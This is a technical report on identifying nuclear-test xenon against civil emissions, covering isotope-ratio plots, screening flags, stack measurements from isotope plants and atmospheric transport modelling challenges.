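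Each isotope ratio of the five-day target matches an explosion of a different age: three or four days for xenon-133m/xenon-133, six or seven for xenon-133m/xenon-131m, and about 15 for xenon-133/xenon-131m. No single age fits all three, so in principle the target's gas is recognizable. But the mismatch is small. For an explosion three and a half days old, the two ratios involving xenon-131m would be only a little over twice the target's, and xenon-131m is hard to measure.

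### How a ratio changes with time

Once xenon has separated from its iodine, each isotope decays independently, apart from the small contribution of xenon-133m to xenon-133. The ratio of isotope *a* to the longer-lived isotope *b* is then

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × e^(−(λ*a* − λ*b*)*t*)

The ratio therefore has a half-life of its own, *H*, which follows from the half-lives of the two isotopes:

1/*H* = 1/*T*a − 1/*T*b

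For xenon-135 and xenon-133, with half-lives of 9.14 and 125.8 hours, *H* is 9.9 hours. It is 2.7 days for xenon-133m/xenon-131m, 3.8 days for xenon-133m/xenon-133 and 9.4 days for xenon-133/xenon-131m.

Suppose gas with the ratios in the first row of the table leaves the ground one day after an explosion and takes three more days to reach a station. The xenon-135/xenon-133 ratio halves about 7.3 times, falling from 7.94 to 0.05. The xenon-133m/xenon-133 ratio falls only from 0.0645 to 0.037. The decay of xenon-133m into xenon-133 hardly affects the result, since all the xenon-133m present at release would add less than 3% to the xenon-133.

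Iodine makes more difference if it stays with the gas. For a parent *p* and its product *d*, the activity of the product is

*A*d(*t*) = *A*d(0) × e^(−λ*d* *t*) + *b* × *A*p(0) × λ*d* / (λ*p* − λ*d*) × (e^(−λ*d* *t*) − e^(−λ*p* *t*))

where *b* is the share of the parent's decays that form the product, about 1.1% for iodine-131 and xenon-131m. A stock of pure iodine-131 with an activity of 1,000 becquerels would contain 2.2 becquerels of xenon-131m after five days. That is a small amount, but an explosion leaves so little xenon-131m at first that the growth changes the ratio. Liu and colleagues' figures fall at nearly the rate for xenon alone. If the gas stayed underground with its iodine instead, xenon-133m/xenon-131m would be about 30 on the fifth day and 5 on the tenth, compared with 55.9 and 13.3 in the table.

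Real tests seem to follow the pattern for gas that keeps its iodine for at least the first day. Kalinowski, Axelsson and colleagues examined 102 recorded releases from underground tests in Nevada, and nearly all lay close to the calculated curve. But these releases happened when crews purged tunnels or drilled back into the cavity, and the earliest came 31.5 hours after the explosion, so they provide no data on gas that bursts out within minutes.

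A single ratio is seldom enough to identify an explosion. After an explosion, all the ratios start above those of a steadily running reactor, but the ones with xenon-135 fall to the reactor's level in less than five days, and xenon-133m/xenon-133 takes about six. Reactors that have just started or stopped can also produce much higher ratios than steady ones. Because every ratio falls with time, gas from a reactor can always be mistaken for old gas from a bomb. The one exception, according to the 2010 paper, is xenon-133m/xenon-131m, which is reliable alone if all the gas came from one source.

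### The four-isotope plot

To get around the unknown age, the 2010 paper combines two ratios. Xenon-135/xenon-133 goes on the vertical axis and xenon-133m/xenon-131m on the horizontal one, both on logarithmic scales. Simulated reactor fuel lies in the upper left and simulated explosions in the lower right, with a straight line between them. A sample is on the civil side if

*R*(135/133) − σ₁ > 10⁻⁶ × (*R*(133m/131m) + σ₂)^4.4388

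where σ₁ and σ₂ are the uncertainties of the two measured ratios. The exponent sets the slope of the line and the factor of 10⁻⁶ its position, which the authors call tentative. Because the formula subtracts one uncertainty and adds the other, a poorly measured sample stays on the explosion side.

The next table applies the formula to three sources, without the uncertainties. The reactor's ratios and the target's xenon-135/xenon-133 ratio were calculated for this report from fission yields and half-lives.

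| Source | Xe-133m/Xe-131m | Xe-135/Xe-133 needed for the civil side | Actual Xe-135/Xe-133 | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor after a long run | 6 | 0.003 | 0.2 to 1 | civil |
| Target, 5 days in reactor, 2 days' decay | 36 | 8.1 | about 0.2 | explosion |
| Explosion, after 2 days | 118 | 1,570 | 1.29 | explosion |

The reactor falls on the reactor side of the line by a factor of at least 60. The target falls on the explosion side by a factor of 40, because its ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m is six times the reactor's, which raises the value needed to reach the reactor side nearly 3,000 times. Power-reactor fuel can also fall on the explosion side, but only if it is fresh and has been in use for less than 20 to 30 days. An accident soon after refuelling could therefore resemble a test, though it would probably release particles as well.

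Decay moves every sample down and to the left, only approximately parallel to the line. The line's slope of 4.44 was chosen so that samples would never cross it, which would make the age of the gas irrelevant. That slope suits gas that keeps its iodine, but for xenon alone the half-lives give a slope of about 6.5. A reactor plume therefore drifts towards the explosion side and would cross the line after eight to eleven days. By then less than a millionth of its xenon-135 would be left, so no station could plot the sample.

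The authors tried the method on 1,875 air samples from Ottawa, Yellowknife, Stockholm, Schauinsland and Bruyères-le-Châtel in France. Each row of the table also includes the samples with all four isotopes, analysed as if the isotope missing from that row had not been measured.

| Isotopes used | Samples | Civil side | Explosion side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 286 | 285 | 1 |
| Without xenon-133m | 305 | 305 | 0 |
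| Without xenon-133 | 288 | 281 | 7 |
| Without xenon-135 | 361 | 270 | 91 |
| Without xenon-131m | 310 | 39 | 271 |

The first row is impressive but needs some caution. Outside Ottawa, most samples contained no radioxenon or only xenon-133, so most of the 286 probably came from Ottawa. The station is close to Chalk River, and fresh gas from the isotope plant there should have fallen on the explosion side. The paper's explanation is that older xenon-131m, from stored waste and iodine-131 production, had mixed with the fresh gas.

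The same kind of mixing could hide a nuclear test. A two-day-old explosion plume might contain 1.2 mBq/m³ of xenon-133m and 0.01 mBq/m³ of xenon-131m. If the local air already contains 0.3 mBq/m³ of old xenon-131m, the xenon-133m/xenon-131m ratio drops from 118 to about 4. At that ratio, a sample counts as civil if its xenon-135/xenon-133 ratio is at least 0.0004, so this one, at 1.29, would be classified as civil. The 2010 paper therefore lists a precisely known xenon-131m background among the conditions for using the method. Its trial on 1,875 samples did not test this danger because it measured false alarms, not missed explosions.

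The last row shows how much the classification depends on xenon-131m. Only 24 of the 310 samples lacked this isotope, so at least 247 samples with all four isotopes fell on the explosion side when the analysis ignored xenon-131m. The formula for this case compares xenon-135/xenon-133 with xenon-133m/xenon-133. A power reactor after a long run would need a xenon-135/xenon-133 ratio of 2.8 to reach the civil side, but its actual ratio is 0.2 to 1, so even ordinary reactor gas falls on the explosion side.

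But xenon-131m is also one of the two isotopes a station is most likely to miss after a test. It builds up slowly and the other, xenon-135, decays quickly, so the two are present together in useful amounts for only a short time. In *Radioxenon Isotopes, Ratios, and Discrimination*, Ely, Eslinger and colleagues simulated a one-kilotonne explosion that releases 0.1% of its xenon, with stations able to detect 0.1 mBq/m³. If the gas escapes within an hour, all four isotopes are detectable out to about 1,000 kilometres. If it escapes after ten hours, the range increases to about 2,500 kilometres, the best result for xenon alone. The three isotopes other than xenon-131m are detectable out to about 2,300 kilometres even after a prompt release, but that set is the worst at separating sources.

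### Research reactors and irradiated air

Uranium other than isotope targets can also spend a short time in a reactor, because research reactors run experiments of all lengths. Hoffman and Berg examined how this affects the ratios measured at Ottawa after Chalk River had stopped making isotopes but kept its reactor running. Many samples fell on the explosion side, whether the comparison used three isotopes or four. They concluded that screening by ratios alone would produce many false alarms near such a reactor, and that analysts would need information from the operator. When they wrote, 124 research reactors worldwide had a similarly strong neutron flux.

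This seems to contradict the 2010 trial, in which almost all of Ottawa's samples fell on the civil side. One possible reason is that the older xenon-131m had thinned out once isotope production ended, so fresh gas kept its original ratio. Another is that xenon-131m was underestimated, which would move samples towards the explosion side. The Ottawa instrument, a SPALAX, has trouble measuring xenon-131m, and Hoffman and Berg often had to estimate it from the signal left over after fitting xenon-133m. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

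Reactors may also produce radioactive xenon without fission. In neutron activation, stable xenon in the air absorbs neutrons. Xenon-132 becomes xenon-133, for example, and xenon-134 becomes xenon-135. In *Nuclear research reactors as source of radioxenon from neutron activation*, Tayyebi and Kalinowski (2025) gathered emission data from five research reactors in the United States, Austria, Germany and South Korea. They found evidence that at least one is a strong source of activated xenon. But the measured ratios do not match their simulations, and other specialists still doubt that activation matters much.

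There is independent evidence that activated xenon can reach a monitoring system. Xenon International recorded unusual xenon isotopes during its acceptance tests in Knoxville, Tennessee, about 20 kilometres from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Observations of Environmental Xe-122, Xe-125, Xe-127, and Xe-129m* links them to air irradiated at the laboratory's Spallation Neutron Source. Weather modelling by Mayer and Ely suggested that they came from that facility, the laboratory's High Flux Isotope Reactor, or both.

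Neutron activation of xenon can produce isotope ratios that resemble those of an explosion, depending on which isotopes are plotted. Kalinowski, Axelsson and colleagues considered five millilitres of natural xenon irradiated for six hours and found that it fell on the explosion side only on the plot without xenon-131m. Xenon-125 and xenon-127 would also indicate activation, because fission makes practically none of either. The fission decay chains at those masses end in stable tellurium and iodine before they reach xenon. However, these two isotopes can also distort the measured ratios.

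### What the chimney data changed

The belief that xenon from isotope plants resembles xenon from explosions came mostly from calculations. In 2009, Saey simulated the irradiation and cooling of targets and found isotope ratios indistinguishable from those of an explosion. This became the standard view, and *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020) still cited it as a reason to look for another gas to monitor.

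The STAX project made direct measurements available by installing detectors in plants' chimneys. *High Resolution Stack Data from Fission Based 99Mo Production* (Friese, Burnett and colleagues) plotted early measurements from the Belgian and Australian plants against the 2010 lines. Six years later, *New insights into isotopic activity ratios of discharges from nuclear facilities* (Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues, 2025) reported that observations from two isotope plants always lay on the civil side of the four-isotope plot. The gas had a much higher ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133m than expected from a freshly dissolved target.

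They simulated five possible causes:

| Possible cause | Result on the four-isotope plot |
|---|---|
| Iodine held in the plant decays into xenon | Civil side, but the shift is too small |
| Xenon and iodine accumulate over successive batches | A little further, still too small |
| Iodine alone accumulates over successive batches | A bit further, still too small |
| Old xenon mixes once with a fresh release | Mostly civil side, covers the full spread |
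| Xenon from a stock of old iodine mixes once with a fresh release | Civil side, extends even further |

Only mixing could account for the whole range of measurements. A plant holds gas in its treatment system, where nearly all the xenon-133m decays while much of the xenon-131m survives. If a small fresh release with a xenon-133m/xenon-131m ratio of 36 mixes with old gas containing nine times as much xenon-131m, that ratio falls to 3.6, and the minimum xenon-135/xenon-133 ratio for the civil side falls from 8.1 to 0.0003. Even if the old gas also doubles the xenon-133, the actual xenon-135/xenon-133 ratio only drops from 0.2 to 0.1, so the mixture is now far over on the civil side.

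So the 2009 calculations may have given the correct isotope ratios for the targets but not for what leaves the chimneys. The discrepancy had puzzled specialists for about 15 years, although a paper had already described the mixing effect in 2006. The effect also fits the explanation given in 2010 for the samples from Ottawa.

The evidence for this finding comes from two plants, and the effect results from how those plants handle gas. A new plant with no old gas in its system, or one that vents a batch directly after a fault, could still release gas close to the target's own isotope mixture. In the simulations, some mixtures of old and fresh gas fell on the explosion side. Mixing also could not explain the full spread on the three-isotope plot that omits xenon-135.

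Reported annual totals are a poor substitute for such measurements. A plant that cannot detect an isotope on most days may count its release on those days as zero or as the detection limit. Kalinowski and colleagues showed with invented data that this choice alone can move a plant's position on the plot by several orders of magnitude.

### When a sample shows only one or two isotopes

In the abstract of the 2025 talk, Friese, Kalinowski and colleagues state that plant releases differ from explosions "whenever 131mXe is present". This condition excludes most samples. Of the 1,875 samples in the 2010 study, 1,549 contained at least one of the four isotopes. About two-thirds of these had no detectable xenon-131m, and 875 contained only xenon-133. The share without xenon-131m would probably be higher if Ottawa were excluded, because the isotope was unusually common there.

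A sample in which only xenon-133 is detected has no isotope ratio to compare. The detection limits for the other isotopes still bound the ratios, but usually too loosely to help identify the source. For example, if a station measures 2 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 and could have detected 0.15 mBq/m³ of xenon-131m, the xenon-133/xenon-131m ratio is above 13. A fresh explosion, a freshly dissolved target and many cases in between all have ratios above 13.

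Friese and colleagues suggest a different use of the chimney data for such samples. Releases of certain isotopes rise and fall together, in a proportion that depends on the type of source. An analyst can assume that a particular type of plant released the xenon-133, estimate how much of another isotope the plant would have released with it, and check whether the station should have detected that amount. With 2 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 from a steadily running reactor, the expected xenon-133m would be about 0.06 mBq/m³, too little for the check to work. The check would be more useful for strong plumes.

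Xenon-133 and xenon-131m are the most common pair, found together in 127 samples in the 2010 study. Two days after an explosion, the activity of xenon-133 is 2,250 times that of xenon-131m, so a plume with 0.15 mBq/m³ of xenon-131m would contain about 340 mBq/m³ of xenon-133. A sample with 0.2 mBq/m³ of xenon-131m and 10 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 has a ratio of 50, so it cannot be pure gas from a recent test. It could be gas from an explosion four to eight weeks earlier, depending on how long the xenon stayed with the iodine that decays into it.

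Gas this old has reached a station before. Xenon from North Korea's 2013 test arrived at Takasaki nearly eight weeks after the explosion, and one sample contained 3.05 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 and 0.57 mBq/m³ of xenon-131m, a ratio of about 5. (Liu and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 1 for these samples, which fits the inverse ratio, xenon-131m to xenon-133.) The 2010 paper suggests using detection limits for missing isotopes and assuming that the gas is no more than, say, two weeks old, but that assumption would have been wrong for the gas detected in 2013.

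The other pairs contain a short-lived isotope, so they show that the gas is fairly fresh. The 2025 finding applies only when xenon-131m is present, so these pairs don't identify the source. In practice, the finding can remove suspicion from many civil samples, but not from the large group that contains only xenon-133.

### The IDC's screening flags

The IDC's reports carry up to four screening flags, one for each ratio in the table below. The software calculates a 95% interval for each ratio and raises the flag if the lower end is above that ratio's limit. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that two of the limits do not work and suggested new values for all four. The table shows estimates from their simulation of how long the ratios from an explosion would stay above each limit.

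| Ratio | Current limit | Explosion above it until | Suggested limit | Explosion above it until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xe-135/Xe-133 | 5 | day 1.3 | 1 | day 2.2 |
| Xe-133m/Xe-133 | 0.3 | before day 1 | 0.01 | day 10 |
| Xe-133m/Xe-131m | 2 | day 18 | 10 | day 11 |
| Xe-133/Xe-131m | 1,000 | day 13 | 500 | day 23 |

By the time a plume from an explosion reaches a station, the first two ratios would usually be below their current limits. In 2017, French analysts, working with Swedish and Canadian colleagues, had already proposed lowering the xenon-133m/xenon-133 limit to 0.1. In ten years of reviewing samples, the national centres had found no ratio from civil sources far above that, so flagging samples above 0.1 would cause few false alarms.

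The French limit would also miss any explosion whose xenon stays with its iodine for the first day. About 3% of iodine-133 decays produce xenon-133m, which then decays 2.4 times as fast as xenon-133. This gives a ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 of about 0.07, and Liu and colleagues' simulation has 0.0645 on the first day. Exceeding the limit is a good sign that the gas separated from its iodine early, before most of the xenon-133 had formed, but the limit doesn't help identify the kind of release recorded in Nevada.

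The suggested limit of 0.01 would catch explosions for about ten days, but it has the opposite weakness of flagging almost every fresh civil plume with measurable xenon-133m. The two targets in the earlier table have ratios of 0.04 and 0.02. Gas from a power reactor after a long run has a ratio of about 0.03 and would take nearly six days to fall below the limit.

Liu and colleagues compared some of the limits with ten years of samples from Charlottesville. More than 5% of the measured xenon-135/xenon-133 ratios were above 5, and so also above 1. More than 5% of the xenon-133m/xenon-131m ratios were above the current limit of 2, but less than 5% were above the suggested limit of 10. All the samples that could be plotted by all four isotopes were on the civil side of the plot, so flags raised by these limits would have been false alarms.

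The xenon-133/xenon-131m flag needs a strong plume, though it otherwise looks much better, since 95% of the Charlottesville ratios were below about 30. With xenon-131m at a detection limit of 0.15 mBq/m³, a sample must contain 75 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 to show a ratio of 500. A faint plume from a test would have no measurable ratio, so it would raise no flag.

Choosing a limit therefore requires an estimate of missed explosions as well as false alarms. Gordon, Gheddou and colleagues (2023) examined both in *Evaluation of Radioxenon Isotopic Ratio Flags and Possible Optimizations*, using about 35,000 IMS samples. They calculated all four ratios with two methods of handling uncertainty and three confidence intervals, then set limits for three false-positive rates, giving 18 ways to choose a limit. They added the signatures of a hypothetical explosion to real samples and counted how often each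 of the 18 raised a flag. Unlike a table of pure explosion ratios, this test includes the background that a real plume would mix with, but its detection rates still depend on the explosion they simulated.

### How uncertain a measured ratio is

If the errors in two concentrations are independent, the relative uncertainty of their ratio is

σ*R* / *R* = √((σ*a* / *C*a)² + (σ*b* / *C*b)²)

A sample with 0.30 ± 0.10 mBq/m³ of xenon-133m and 0.20 ± 0.08 mBq/m³ of xenon-131m has a xenon-133m/xenon-131m ratio of 1.5 ± 0.8. The formula for the four-isotope plot raises this ratio to the power of 4.44, which magnifies the uncertainty. It also requires adding the uncertainty to the ratio, which gives 2.3 instead of 1.5. The sample then needs a xenon-135/xenon-133 ratio more than six times as high to fall on the civil side.

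A systematic error has a similar effect. An error as large as the 25% discrepancy in xenon-131m between the Stockholm station and the laboratory would change the requirement by a factor of 2.7. That would be enough to decide how a sample close to the line is classified, though it is tolerable for a sample far from it.

The simple formula also fails when the isotope in the denominator is barely detectable, because dividing by a number that could be almost zero gives a lopsided range of possible ratios. Gordon (2017), in *the Chances for Detecting Nuclear Test Signatures of Prompt and Early Releases*, compared Fieller's theorem with the Bayesian method that the IDC uses. Fieller's theorem gives an interval directly from the errors of both measurements. The Bayesian method also includes prior knowledge, for instance that a concentration cannot be negative.

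Uncertainty affects the flags and the plot in opposite ways. A sample with a wide interval usually raises no flag, because the interval's lower end is low. On the plot, the same uncertainty keeps the sample on the explosion side. An analyst who checks only one of the two could dismiss a sample that the other does not rule out as an explosion.

Collection time changes the ratio as well, because xenon-135 decays while the station is still drawing in air. For a steady plume, the ratio of the activities in the sample, *R*s, is related to the ratio in the air by

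*R*s = *R* × (λ*b* / λ*a*) × (1 − e^(−λ*a* τ)) / (1 − e^(−λ*b* τ))

where τ is the collection time. For xenon-135/xenon-133, the sample's ratio is 82% of the plume's after six hours of collection, 68% after 12 hours and 49% after 24. The IDC's concentration formula corrects for this, but only for a steady plume. *Ratios on Multiple Isotope Ratio Chart* (2025) examines how collection and processing times can shift samples on these plots.

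### Adding a third ratio

In *Three-dimensional space analysis of radioxenon isotopic activity ratios*, Kalinowski and Yamba use a newer method that plots each sample on three axes, one for each isotope ratio. As the gas ages, its point moves along a nearly straight path. An analyst who looks along that path sees the point stay still, whatever the gas's age, and can compare it with known sources. The analyst can also estimate the age by looking from the side to see how far the point has moved.

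In *Nuclear event source type characterization with three-dimensional spatial analysis*, Kalinowski, Yamba and Steinhauser (2025) applied the first view to Nevada releases, isotope plants, the Fukushima accident and several simulations. To their surprise, each type of source formed a narrow line, with ambiguity only where two lines crossed. That would be a large improvement, especially because the plot used xenon-135, xenon-133m and xenon-133, the combination that fails in two dimensions.

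With three isotopes, any two ratios determine the third, since xenon-135/xenon-133 is xenon-135/xenon-133m multiplied by xenon-133m/xenon-133. The third axis therefore adds no new measurement, and this constraint may account for some of the narrowness of the lines. A convincing test would count how many samples the method assigns to the right source, using samples that were not used to draw the lines.

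Kalinowski and Yamba tested the dating by comparing the calculated ages of the 102 Nevada releases with the recorded times. For the 42 releases that lasted less than an hour, the average error was 0.76 hours, with a standard deviation of 11 hours. The average was small because errors in both directions largely cancelled out, and a single estimate could easily be wrong by half a day. Such an estimate could still help an analyst check whether a plume matches a seismic event.

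The dating method also has a narrow range. The set without xenon-131m works from the first day after an explosion to about the eleventh. The other two sets with xenon-135 become usable only after 10 or 11 days, when about one atom of xenon-135 in 80 million is left. The set without xenon-135 becomes usable only after 61 days, when almost no xenon-133m is left.

Another approach does not use a single dividing line. Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Connecting underground nuclear explosion gas-release ranges*, start from the fact that IMS samples routinely show explosion-like ratios that come from nuclear facilities. They simulate many ways gas could leave an explosion cavity, including slow seepage and cases where molten rock traps some of the parent isotopes. They then score each sample by how well its ratios fit this set of scenarios at each possible release time. A wide set of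 scenarios makes an unusual test less likely to go unnoticed, but it also makes civil gas more likely to fit.

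## Tracing a detection to its source with weather models

When a sample contains only xenon-133, analysts cannot use isotope ratios, but they can still work out where the air came from. Atmospheric transport models use weather data to calculate how gas travels and thins out, so analysts can estimate which plants may have contributed to a sample and roughly how much. The predicted amount for a single sample is quite often wrong by more than a factor of five, even when the main plants' releases are known.

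### Running a model forward and backward

Most of these models represent the gas as many imaginary particles. In a forward run, the modeller releases the particles at a plant's chimney. Every few minutes of simulated time, the program moves each particle with the wind and adds a small random shift for turbulence. It then calculates the concentration at a station from the number of particles nearby. The teams in Maurer, Galmarini and colleagues (2022), *Third international challenge to model the medium- to long-range transport of radioxenon*, used between 15,000 and 6.6 million particles for each hour of release, and most followed them for two weeks to a month.

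In a backward run, the program releases particles at the station for the hours when the station was collecting air, then follows them back in time. A release from a place where many particles passed close to the ground would have contributed strongly to the sample.

Backward runs suit an unexplained detection because each one covers all the possible sources of a single sample, whereas a forward run covers a single plant and all the stations downwind of it. The CTBTO makes backward runs routinely, and slides by Becker (2004) already show a system that computes them for all 80 radionuclide stations. The IDC's software can combine the results with a list of known civil sources.

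In principle, both directions should give the same answer for a given plant and station. Whether they do in practice was still a discussion topic for the CTBTO's atmospheric transport modelling workshop, scheduled for 17–19 November 2026 in Vienna.

### From releases to a concentration

Doubling a release doubles the concentration it causes, and the contributions of different sources simply add up. The concentration at a station is therefore

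*C* = *d*₁*Q*₁ + *d*₂*Q*₂ + *d*₃*Q*₃ + …

Each *Q* is the amount that one source released on one day. Each *d* is a dilution factor, the concentration that one unit of that release causes in the sample. The dilution factors come from the transport model. Each isotope needs its own because the factors include radioactive decay during transport.

In the invented example below, an isotope plant and a power plant are both upwind of a station that collects a sample on Wednesday. Releases are in trillions of becquerels of xenon-133, and dilution factors are in mBq/m³ per trillion becquerels.

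| Source and day | Release | Dilution factor | Contribution (mBq/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotope plant, Monday | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Isotope plant, Tuesday | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Power plant, Monday | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Power plant, Tuesday | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.82 |

If the station measures 1.00 mBq/m³, subtracting the civil contribution of 0.82 leaves 0.18 mBq/m³. In *Successes in the Monitoring of Noble Gas Backgrounds at the Release Source*, Metz, Bowyer and Friese outline the same procedure for the Belgian plant at Fleurus: they run the plant's measured release rate through a transport model and subtract the modelled concentration from the measured one.

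To judge the remainder, the analyst needs its uncertainty, which combines the uncertainty of the measurement, σ*m*, with that of the predicted civil contribution, σ*c*:

σ*r* = √(σ*m*² + σ*c*²)

With a measurement error of 0.10 mBq/m³ and a prediction error of 50%, σ*r* is 0.42. A remainder of 0.18 is less than half of that, so it gives no reason to look for another source.

A reading of 3.00 mBq/m³ would exceed the predicted 0.82 by 2.18, about five times the uncertainty. Large errors in transport models are far more common than a normal distribution would suggest, so this excess would not be the overwhelming evidence of another source that it would be if the errors were normally distributed. In the third challenge, an average of 31% of the simulated values for St. John's in Canada and 22% for Schauinsland in Germany were more than a factor of five away from the measurement. If the prediction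 of 0.82 were too low by a factor of five, the two plants would have contributed 4.1 mBq/m³, which is more than the whole reading.

### Errors in the wind and in the releases

Each contribution is a dilution factor multiplied by a release, so a relative error in either one causes the same relative error in the contribution. If both have errors that are small and independent, the combined relative error is the square root of the sum of the squared relative errors. For example, errors of 40% in the dilution factor and 30% in the release produce an error of 50% in the contribution.

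Errors in the dilution factor come largely from the wind data. If the modelled wind were wrong by one metre per second for three days, the modelled plume would be about 260 kilometres from its true position. A station near the edge of the plume might then record a strong signal that the model places somewhere else. Most teams in the third challenge used weather data with a grid spacing of half a degree to one degree, or about 55 to 110 kilometres from north to south, which is too coarse to show individual valleys and hills.

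Schauinsland is particularly difficult to model because the station stands on a mountain at 1,208 metres. The models smooth the mountain out, which can leave the station several hundred metres above the simulated ground. Modellers therefore have to decide which layer of air to compare with the measurements.

In *Influence of background sources and topographic resolution*, Jonko, Costigan and colleagues (2025) compared a 9-kilometre grid with one that narrowed to 1 kilometre. The finer grid better captured how plumes respond to local winds, but its advantage shrank with distance from the source as the plumes spread and mixed.

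The timing of the releases matters as well as the total. The isotope plant in the example released 4.5 trillion becquerels over two days, an average of 2.25 trillion a day. An analyst who knew only the average would calculate a contribution of 2.25 × 0.7, or 1.58 mBq/m³, instead of 0.70. The predicted total would rise to 1.70, leaving a remainder of −0.70 for the 1.00 mBq/m³ sample. This estimate is too high because the wind from the plant reached the station mainly on the day when the plant released little.

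Daily or hourly stack data avoid this error, but they help less as distance grows. Maurer and colleagues cite a year-long simulation by Generoso and colleagues in which stack data from Fleurus clearly improved the results for Paris, 250 kilometres away, but made no difference at Spitsbergen. Over long distances, gas released on different days mixes and errors in the modelled wind accumulate. Hourly data add little to daily data when a station collects air for 12 to 24 hours, as most did when researchers studied this. Hourly data may help more with newer equipment that samples every six hours.

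### The modelling challenges

Since 2015, groups from around the world have tested their models on real stack data in three challenges. In the first, described in *International Challenge to Predict the Impact of Radioxenon Releases* (2016), they used measured releases from Fleurus to predict the xenon-133 readings at Schauinsland. In the second, reported in *International challenge to model the long-range transport of radioxenon*, 17 organizations modeled transport from the plant in Sydney to six monitoring stations, where very few samples contained xenon above the detection limit.

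The third challenge, held in 2019, was much larger. Fourteen organizations from ten countries simulated radioactive xenon levels at four stations from June to November 2014, or at least from July to September. Fleurus and Chalk River provided daily stack emissions data, and the organizers supplied emissions estimates for seven other isotope and research facilities, 168 power plants and 24 research reactors.

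The teams simulated a release of one becquerel from each of the two plants on each of 183 days, which gave the dilution factors. The organizers multiplied these by the real releases and added up the contributions, so the teams did not need to see the confidential stack data. This method also let the organizers rerun the comparison with different release figures, and it made it hard for a team to adjust its model to the known readings.

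The main score is the sum of four measures, each between 0 and 1: the squared correlation, the lack of overall bias, the share of predictions within a factor of five, and the accuracy in telling detections from non-detections. A perfect simulation would score 4. The table gives the median scores for June to November for simulations using either daily stack data or a constant rate from published annual totals for Fleurus and Chalk River.

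| Sources included | Score with stack data | Score with annual totals |
|---|---|---|
| All known sources | 2.32 | 2.51 |
| Fleurus and Chalk River only | 2.02 | 2.20 |

On average, simulations using stack data scored slightly lower than those using annual totals. A second score, which compares bias and the size and pattern of the variations, was almost the same for both when the simulation included all sources. Maurer and colleagues explain that good data on two sources cannot make up for poor data on many others and for errors in the wind. Some errors may also have cancelled out by chance. Adding rough estimates for all the other sources raised the scores by about 18%.

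The annual totals were also unusually accurate. The constant rate for Chalk River, 21.4 trillion becquerels a day, agreed closely with the average of the stack data. The older estimate of 15,000 trillion becquerels a year implies a rate about twice as high, so a modeller using it would have done worse.

Maurer and colleagues then looked only at samples in which the two plants accounted for at least half of the xenon. In these, stack data improved the scores by about 10% on average, ranging from 0.2% to 14% depending on the selection method. Some of this gain comes from the selection itself, because two of the four methods kept a sample only if the contribution calculated from stack data was close to the measured concentration. The benefit was least clear when they selected samples from simulated values alone.

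Stack data can still make a large difference for a single sample, as shown by four of the six Charlottesville samples that Maurer and colleagues examined. These samples are not typical, because they were chosen for their link to days when Chalk River released far more or less than usual. The remainders are calculated here from their figures, and all values are in mBq/m³ of xenon-133.

| Collection began (2014) | Measured | Predicted with stack data | Remainder | Predicted with annual totals | Remainder |
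|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June | 5.63 | 4.95 | 0.68 | 3.71 | 1.92 |
| 2 August | 18.51 | 4.01 | 14.50 | 1.16 | 17.35 |
| 1 October | 4.80 | 7.52 | −2.72 | 3.28 | 1.52 |
| 2 November | 0.53 | 1.24 | −0.71 | 21.06 | −20.53 |

For the November sample, the estimated contribution from Chalk River is 20.70 mBq/m³ assuming a constant release rate based on the annual total, but 0.88 mBq/m³ using the stack data. The plant must have released only about 4% of its usual amount on the days that affected the sample. An analyst relying on the annual total would have greatly overestimated the plant's contribution and could have attributed xenon from a real nuclear test to the plant.

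The August sample is more worrying because the model leaves 78% of its xenon unexplained even with stack data, although no nuclear test is known to have taken place in 2014. A misplaced plume or a missing source can therefore leave a large positive remainder, so such a remainder is weak evidence of an explosion without other support.

In Stockholm, the stack data mattered less because Fleurus was seldom the main source. For a sample from 27 July, for instance, the model predicted 0.60 mBq/m³, of which Fleurus contributed 0.05 and other facilities the rest. The station also measured 0.60 mBq/m³, but for a sample three weeks earlier it measured 1.71 mBq/m³ and the model predicted only 0.27 mBq/m³.

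### Whether more models help

Averaging many simulations should reduce errors that differ from one model to the next. The third challenge collected about 30 simulations for each station. Maurer and colleagues removed near-duplicates, combined the remaining 16 to 21, and compared the result with the samples above the detection limit.

| Station | Samples above the limit | Correlation with measurements | Root mean square error (mBq/m³) |
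|---|---|---|---|
| St. John's, Canada | 118 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Schauinsland, Germany | 88 | 0.53 | 1.2 |
| Stockholm, Sweden | 241 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| Charlottesville, United States | 236 | 0.68 | 9.3 |

A correlation of 0.22 means the combined simulation accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the Stockholm measurements. The correlation was higher at Charlottesville, but so was the error, because Chalk River's plumes were very strong. In both places, many measurements were higher than nearly all the simulations, which suggests the list of emissions was incomplete.

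Many of the simulations also used the same transport model, the same weather data or both, so together they contained only about as much information as three or four truly different models. If 20 such simulations point to the same plant, an analyst should not treat that as 20 separate confirmations. Maurer and colleagues suggest using a set of deliberately varied weather forecasts instead.

The best model varied by station. One of the CTBTO's two entries had the highest score at St. John's, 3.36, but scored slightly below the average at Schauinsland, where an entry from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute came first.

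Schauinsland also allows a rough comparison with the first challenge. The share of combined predictions within a factor of five rose from 61% to 85%. Better models may not explain the rise, because the first challenge took place in winter, when transport to a mountain station is harder to simulate, and nearly all its simulations included only Fleurus.

### Asking whether known plants are a plausible source

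Because current stack data are not available for every plant, Kalinowski and colleagues have built predictive source models, which describe how a plant usually releases xenon, based on its past stack data. A model can be a few typical values, a pattern over the working day, or a distribution of how often the plant releases a given amount.

In simulations for stations such as Stockholm and Melbourne, releases based on the distribution usually gave the largest share of predictions within a factor of five, but also the largest root mean square error. Kalinowski and colleagues got the best accuracy and the least bias with actual stack data. This makes sense because a distribution can correctly include large puffs without showing which day they occurred. It is therefore better suited to estimating the range of possible civil contributions than to subtracting the contribution from a particular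 sample.

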